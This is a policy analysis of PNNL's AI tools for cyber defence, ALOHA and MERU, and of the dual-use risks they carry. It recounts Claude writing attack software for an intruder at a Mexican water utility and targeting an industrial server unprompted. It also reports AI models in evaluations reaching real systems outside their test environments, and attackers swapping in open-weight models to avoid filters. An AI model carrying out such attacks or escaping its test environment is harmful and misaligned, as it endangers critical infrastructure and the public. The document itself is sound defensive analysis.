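PNNL has another AI system for defenders, MERU (Multimodal Entity Relationship Unification), that is further along than ALOHA. *AI Effort Moves from Novelty to Front Lines of National Lab's Cyber*, a PNNL news release from March 2026, announced that the laboratory was using the system, which came from research led by Mahantesh Halappanavar, in its own computing operations.

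MERU links several databases on attackers' methods and software flaws, combines them with information about an organisation's own computers, and sends defenders an updated picture several times a day. It doesn't carry out attacks. Joseph Aguayo, PNNL's deputy chief information security officer, says it helps defenders ask, "What 10 things can I do today to protect my network?"

That question is more relevant to slow repair than the one ALOHA addresses. A team that can fix ten things a day and has a thousand on its list gains a lot from choosing the right ten. The team can then use ALOHA to test whether one of those fixes stops a particular attack. The two systems could therefore complement each other, though PNNL has not announced any plan to combine them.

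There is also little public evidence that MERU improves security. PNNL calls the early results promising and mentions quicker identification of the most pressing threats, but gives no figures. Still, the laboratory's IT staff evaluated the research and decided to try it on a network they are responsible for. No one outside ALOHA's team has publicly done the same with ALOHA.

The difference could have innocent explanations. The research behind MERU first appeared about four years before the release, while Truong only received funding for ALOHA in late 2024. A security chief also takes less risk using software that reads databases than using an agent that can delete files.

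As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone using ALOHA to defend a working network. Anthropic describes the water plant experiment as a "proof of concept". The researchers told SIGNAL Media that they were integrating the technology into other products and talking to possible partners in government and industry. Anthropic is the only one they have named.

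## Whether the same tool could help attackers

ALOHA is a dual-use technology, meaning people can use it to protect or to harm. It turns a description of an attack into a working attack, and the process is the same whoever owns the target. IT Brew reports that ALOHA "can help hackers, too", so PNNL's team has to consider how to prevent misuse.

Willis would feed the Conti manuals to ALOHA to help defenders prepare, but software that gets every attack in them working would be just as useful to one of the gang's affiliates. Axios says ALOHA lowers the barrier for organisations without the budget or expert staff for traditional emulation. It could do the same for would-be attackers, many of whom also lack money and expertise.

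Attackers would also care less about some of ALOHA's shortcomings. If it replaces a failed step with a different method, the reconstruction may be less faithful, but an attacker doesn't need to match an earlier attack. Attackers do need to avoid detection, though, and ALOHA may be fairly easy to detect. The reconstructions by Choi and colleagues ran with antivirus software switched off, and nobody has reported a test of ALOHA against defenders who didn't know it was coming.

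Anthropic accepts that better models could help both attackers and defenders, and could increase the number of attackers able to target critical infrastructure. It gives this as a reason for working with PNNL. Favaro mentions a benefit to Anthropic's own safety work in PNNL's release, but that benefit is hard to judge because neither Anthropic nor PNNL has given an example of a change to Claude that came out of the ALOHA work.

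### The intrusion at a Mexican water utility

In January 2026, the month PNNL announced ALOHA, an intruder broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, and used Claude for much of the technical work. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, describes the case.

The utility was one victim of a campaign against Mexican government organisations that lasted from December 2025 to February 2026. Another company, Gambit Security, recovered a large collection of material from the campaign in late February and asked Dragos to help with the part about the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly attack scripts that AI had written. Claude handled the planning and the attack software, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. (Infosecurity Magazine's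 *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* gives the dates of the whole campaign as those of the attack on the utility.)

The intruder had not set out to attack industrial equipment and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. While surveying the office network, Claude identified a server connected with the utility's operational technology, classified it as an important target and tried to get in by guessing passwords. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had breached the operational technology.

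All the methods were based on publicly known ones, and Dragos says that current AI models don't give attackers any new capability specific to industrial systems. But AI let the intruder work faster and with less expertise. Claude wrote the 17,000-line main attack program and revised it whenever something failed. Dragos estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days or weeks.

PNNL makes nearly the same claim about ALOHA, including the automatic repairs. The intruder evidently got a similar benefit without PNNL's software, which weakens the argument that keeping ALOHA private would deny attackers this kind of help. But Dragos's estimate has the same weakness as PNNL's, because nobody timed a human intruder doing the same job. Dragos also couldn't identify the intruder and could study only what Gambit had recovered.

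Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and concludes that operators need more of it, so it has some incentive to make the threat look serious. But its account is fairly restrained. It reports the failure as plainly as the successes, and says public discussion of AI attacks on infrastructure has sometimes amplified hype.

### Booz Allen's tests on industrial equipment

In October 2026, Booz Allen's AI agents got further than the intruder in Monterrey had. Townsend reports that the consultancy gave them eight scenarios in its own isolated laboratory, and they met every objective. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. No public account of the 2025 water plant test describes ALOHA moving physical equipment.

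Sources differ on what the 16-minute figure for these tests covers. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) applies it to both breaching the control networks and manipulating the equipment. Townsend applies it only to reaching the control network, which is the safer reading.

A perfect score also makes the result less informative, because it doesn't show what would have stopped the agents. A utility can't infer from eight scenarios in one laboratory how often such an attack would succeed against its own plant, with its own equipment and staff who may notice something odd. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest. It used the announcement of an earlier report on AI attackers to promote Vellox Labs Guile, a product that defends against them.

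That earlier report, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), says that a leading model can now carry out a complete attack on a real network by itself. It also cites real cases, including an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 and described as almost entirely the work of AI. An AI agent that could complete a long attack was still a novelty when PNNL ran its water plant test in the summer of 2025, but no longer was by the end of 2026.

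Frenos, another security company, tested only the planning stage. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan an attack. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. PNNL's own account of failed steps shows that a plan is much less than a working attack. But Frenos used a fairly simple scaffold, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one would have raised the scores.

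### Permission and a copy of the network

Defenders have permission to attack their own systems, so they can run ALOHA openly, as often as they like, and study every failure. An intruder whose failed attempts are noticed may lose access. In CISA's test, the water utility's staff isolated each of the three workstations within 20 minutes, which leaves an agent little time to keep trying.

This advantage depends on somebody watching, and the government body in the same exercise noticed nothing. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already survey a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts.

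Defenders also need time to get permission. Booz Allen compares the defender to someone competing in a weight vest, because of approval chains, regulations, split responsibilities and tight budgets. Attackers don't have to wait for the victim's internal approvals. A small utility may have a short approval chain but probably has the tightest budget.

A defender can also practise on a copy of the network, while an attacker usually has to discover what is there during the attack. This lack of knowledge used to protect industrial systems particularly well. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, notes that the expertise and effort these systems demand often discourage hackers. AI is weakening this protection. In Monterrey, Claude recognised the industrial connection within hours without being told to look for one, and Booz Allen's agents handled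 unfamiliar systems.

The copy is still worth having, but partly because defenders need it. Sabin points out that unexpected traffic can disturb industrial equipment, so even a failed attack may interrupt essential services. A utility therefore can't safely run ALOHA on its working pumps, while a criminal who wants a ransom may not mind if the pumps stop.

### The ability to change the network

The defender's best advantage is being able to change the network. If ALOHA finds a way in, the defender can close it, and the attacker's copy of the tool has to find another. Defenders can also use decoys. According to ExecutiveBiz, Booz Allen's Guile plants signals in a network to lure attacking AI towards decoys and away from important systems. MITRE's developers warned in 2022 that decoys would easily mislead Caldera's planners. An LLM may be harder to fool than a planner that follows fixed rules,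 but it still has to act on what it finds in the network.

Defenders are slow to make changes, so a faster tool available to everyone could make things worse for a while. Suppose a detailed threat report comes out, and a copycat wants to repeat the attack on a company that needs 43 days to patch, the median in Verizon's study. If the copycat needs three weeks to rebuild the attack by hand, the company is exposed for 22 days, but if something like ALOHA cuts that to three hours, the company is exposed for nearly all 43.

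The company can avoid most of this if it uses the same three hours to test a stopgap. So if both sides have the tool, it helps defenders who can act on the result the same day and hurts those who can't. The second group probably includes many of the small organisations that Truong most wants to help, and they would be exposed to the copycat even if they had ALOHA themselves.

This example assumes the copycat starts from the public report. The gang behind the original attack already has a working version and gains little from a reconstruction. Skilled government hackers can write their own tools. ALOHA would probably make the most difference to people who can find a good description of an attack but can't yet carry it out.

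### Restricted models

AI companies can give defenders access to powerful models that they withhold from the public, but a good scaffold can reduce that advantage. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the models tried to break into a live network, only Claude Mythos, which has restricted access, finished. A cheap scaffold, or harness, then closed the gap with Mythos. Booz Allen concludes that testing models on their own understates the risk, which comes from the combination of a model, its scaffold, its tools and its freedom to act.

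Frenos's results aren't reassuring either. The strongest foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in 36.2% of planning attempts. That was better than three models the researchers considered frontier models, whose success rates ranged from 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos didn't name any of the models, so outsiders can't tell whether those three were less capable, refused some requests, or both. The strongest American open-weight model succeeded in only 5.2% of attempts.

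PNNL used Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model that any customer could buy, including a criminal. PNNL's team also had a scaffold and a set of tools written by experts, which other customers lacked. If a good scaffold can make up for a weaker model, restricting models protects less than it seems to, and the decision on whether to release ALOHA matters more.

### When the model refuses

AI companies can also try to stop misuse when a user makes a request. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that its generally available models have filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse. PNNL said in its release that hackers have "unfettered access" to advanced AI. That is too strong for commercial models, but the intruder in Monterrey still used two of them to do a great deal of work. Anthropic may have improved its safeguards since then.

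Truong has the opposite worry, telling IT Brew that LLMs may someday refuse prompts that lead to attacks, even when the user has approval. The team would then have to work with the AI companies on how to do the research safely, or write better specifications.

Better wording only partly helps the model tell defenders from attackers. A request to copy payroll records from a test server may look exactly like a request to steal them from a real one, and an attacker can claim to have permission. The model can't reliably check who owns the machine, so a stricter filter will stop more criminals but also block more honest defenders.

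A refusal could also spoil a test without anyone noticing. If the model declines to carry out step 40 of a reconstruction and ALOHA records this as an ordinary failure, the defender may think the new protection worked, and steps 41 to 100 may never run. A useful log would have to distinguish steps the network blocked from steps the model refused to carry out. PNNL hasn't said how ALOHA handles refusals.

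The obvious solution is approved access, in which the AI company verifies a customer's identity and relaxes its filters for legitimate security work. PNNL is easy to approve because it is a government laboratory and already Anthropic's partner. A water utility with one IT person is harder to approve, and there are many utilities. Someone would have to check the applicants and prevent the theft of approved accounts. If this process is too much trouble for small utilities, strict filters would block the people ALOHA is meant for, while attackers could run open-weight models themselves.

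### Whether to release ALOHA

Truong hopes to release ALOHA as open-source software and Willis is more cautious, but the obstacles they described to SIGNAL Media are procedural. The laboratory's commercialisation office has to put the software through a review that includes proving it is "safe and secure". Neither told SIGNAL that the risk of misuse was a reason to keep the code private, although IT Brew's account shows that the team is aware of the risk.

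It is also unclear whether "safe and secure" means that the software has no dangerous bugs, that it would not be very useful to a criminal, or both. Bugs are the main concern for most scientific software, but usefulness to criminals probably matters more for ALOHA. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public decision on the release.

There is a reasonable case for making ALOHA open source. Small organisations could use it without paying for a licence, and outside experts could finally check PNNL's claims. Competent attackers already seem to manage without it. Caldera has been open source for years, and attackers can already get Claude to write tools, as they did in Monterrey. Willis said in PNNL's release that every team in the finals of the hacking competition at the latest DEF CON was using AI to help with its attacks.

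ALOHA might help less competent attackers. The intruder in Monterrey had to direct Claude through the building of an attack program, but if PNNL released ALOHA, it would come with tools that PNNL's experts had already written. Attackers could also replace Claude with an open-weight model to avoid Anthropic's filters and monitoring. PNNL hasn't shown how well ALOHA works with other models, but Booz Allen's experience with its cheap harness suggests that PNNL shouldn't assume it would work badly. PNNL could not take the code back if criminals started using it.

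Honest users could also cause harm by accident. Anthropic and other companies disclosed that in 2026, AI models in some cybersecurity evaluations reached real systems outside the test environment. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance on securing such environments. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject. PNNL describes ALOHA's test environment as offline, but some people who download the tool may not build theirs as carefully.

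PNNL could let others use ALOHA without publishing it, by running it as a service for utilities that it or CISA has vetted. PNNL would keep control of the code, the prepared tools and the test network. Small utilities wouldn't have to build their own test networks, though PNNL would need to model equipment like theirs. Vetting users would be slow, and PNNL might be able to serve only a few dozen a year.

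PNNL could also publish results from ALOHA instead of the tool itself. If a run on the model water plant shows that a common alarm misses an attack, PNNL could release a corrected alarm and advice on closing the gap. Attackers would learn something from this too, as they do from any security advice, but much less than from a program that runs the attack for them. A utility could use the advice without having staff who know how to operate an AI agent.
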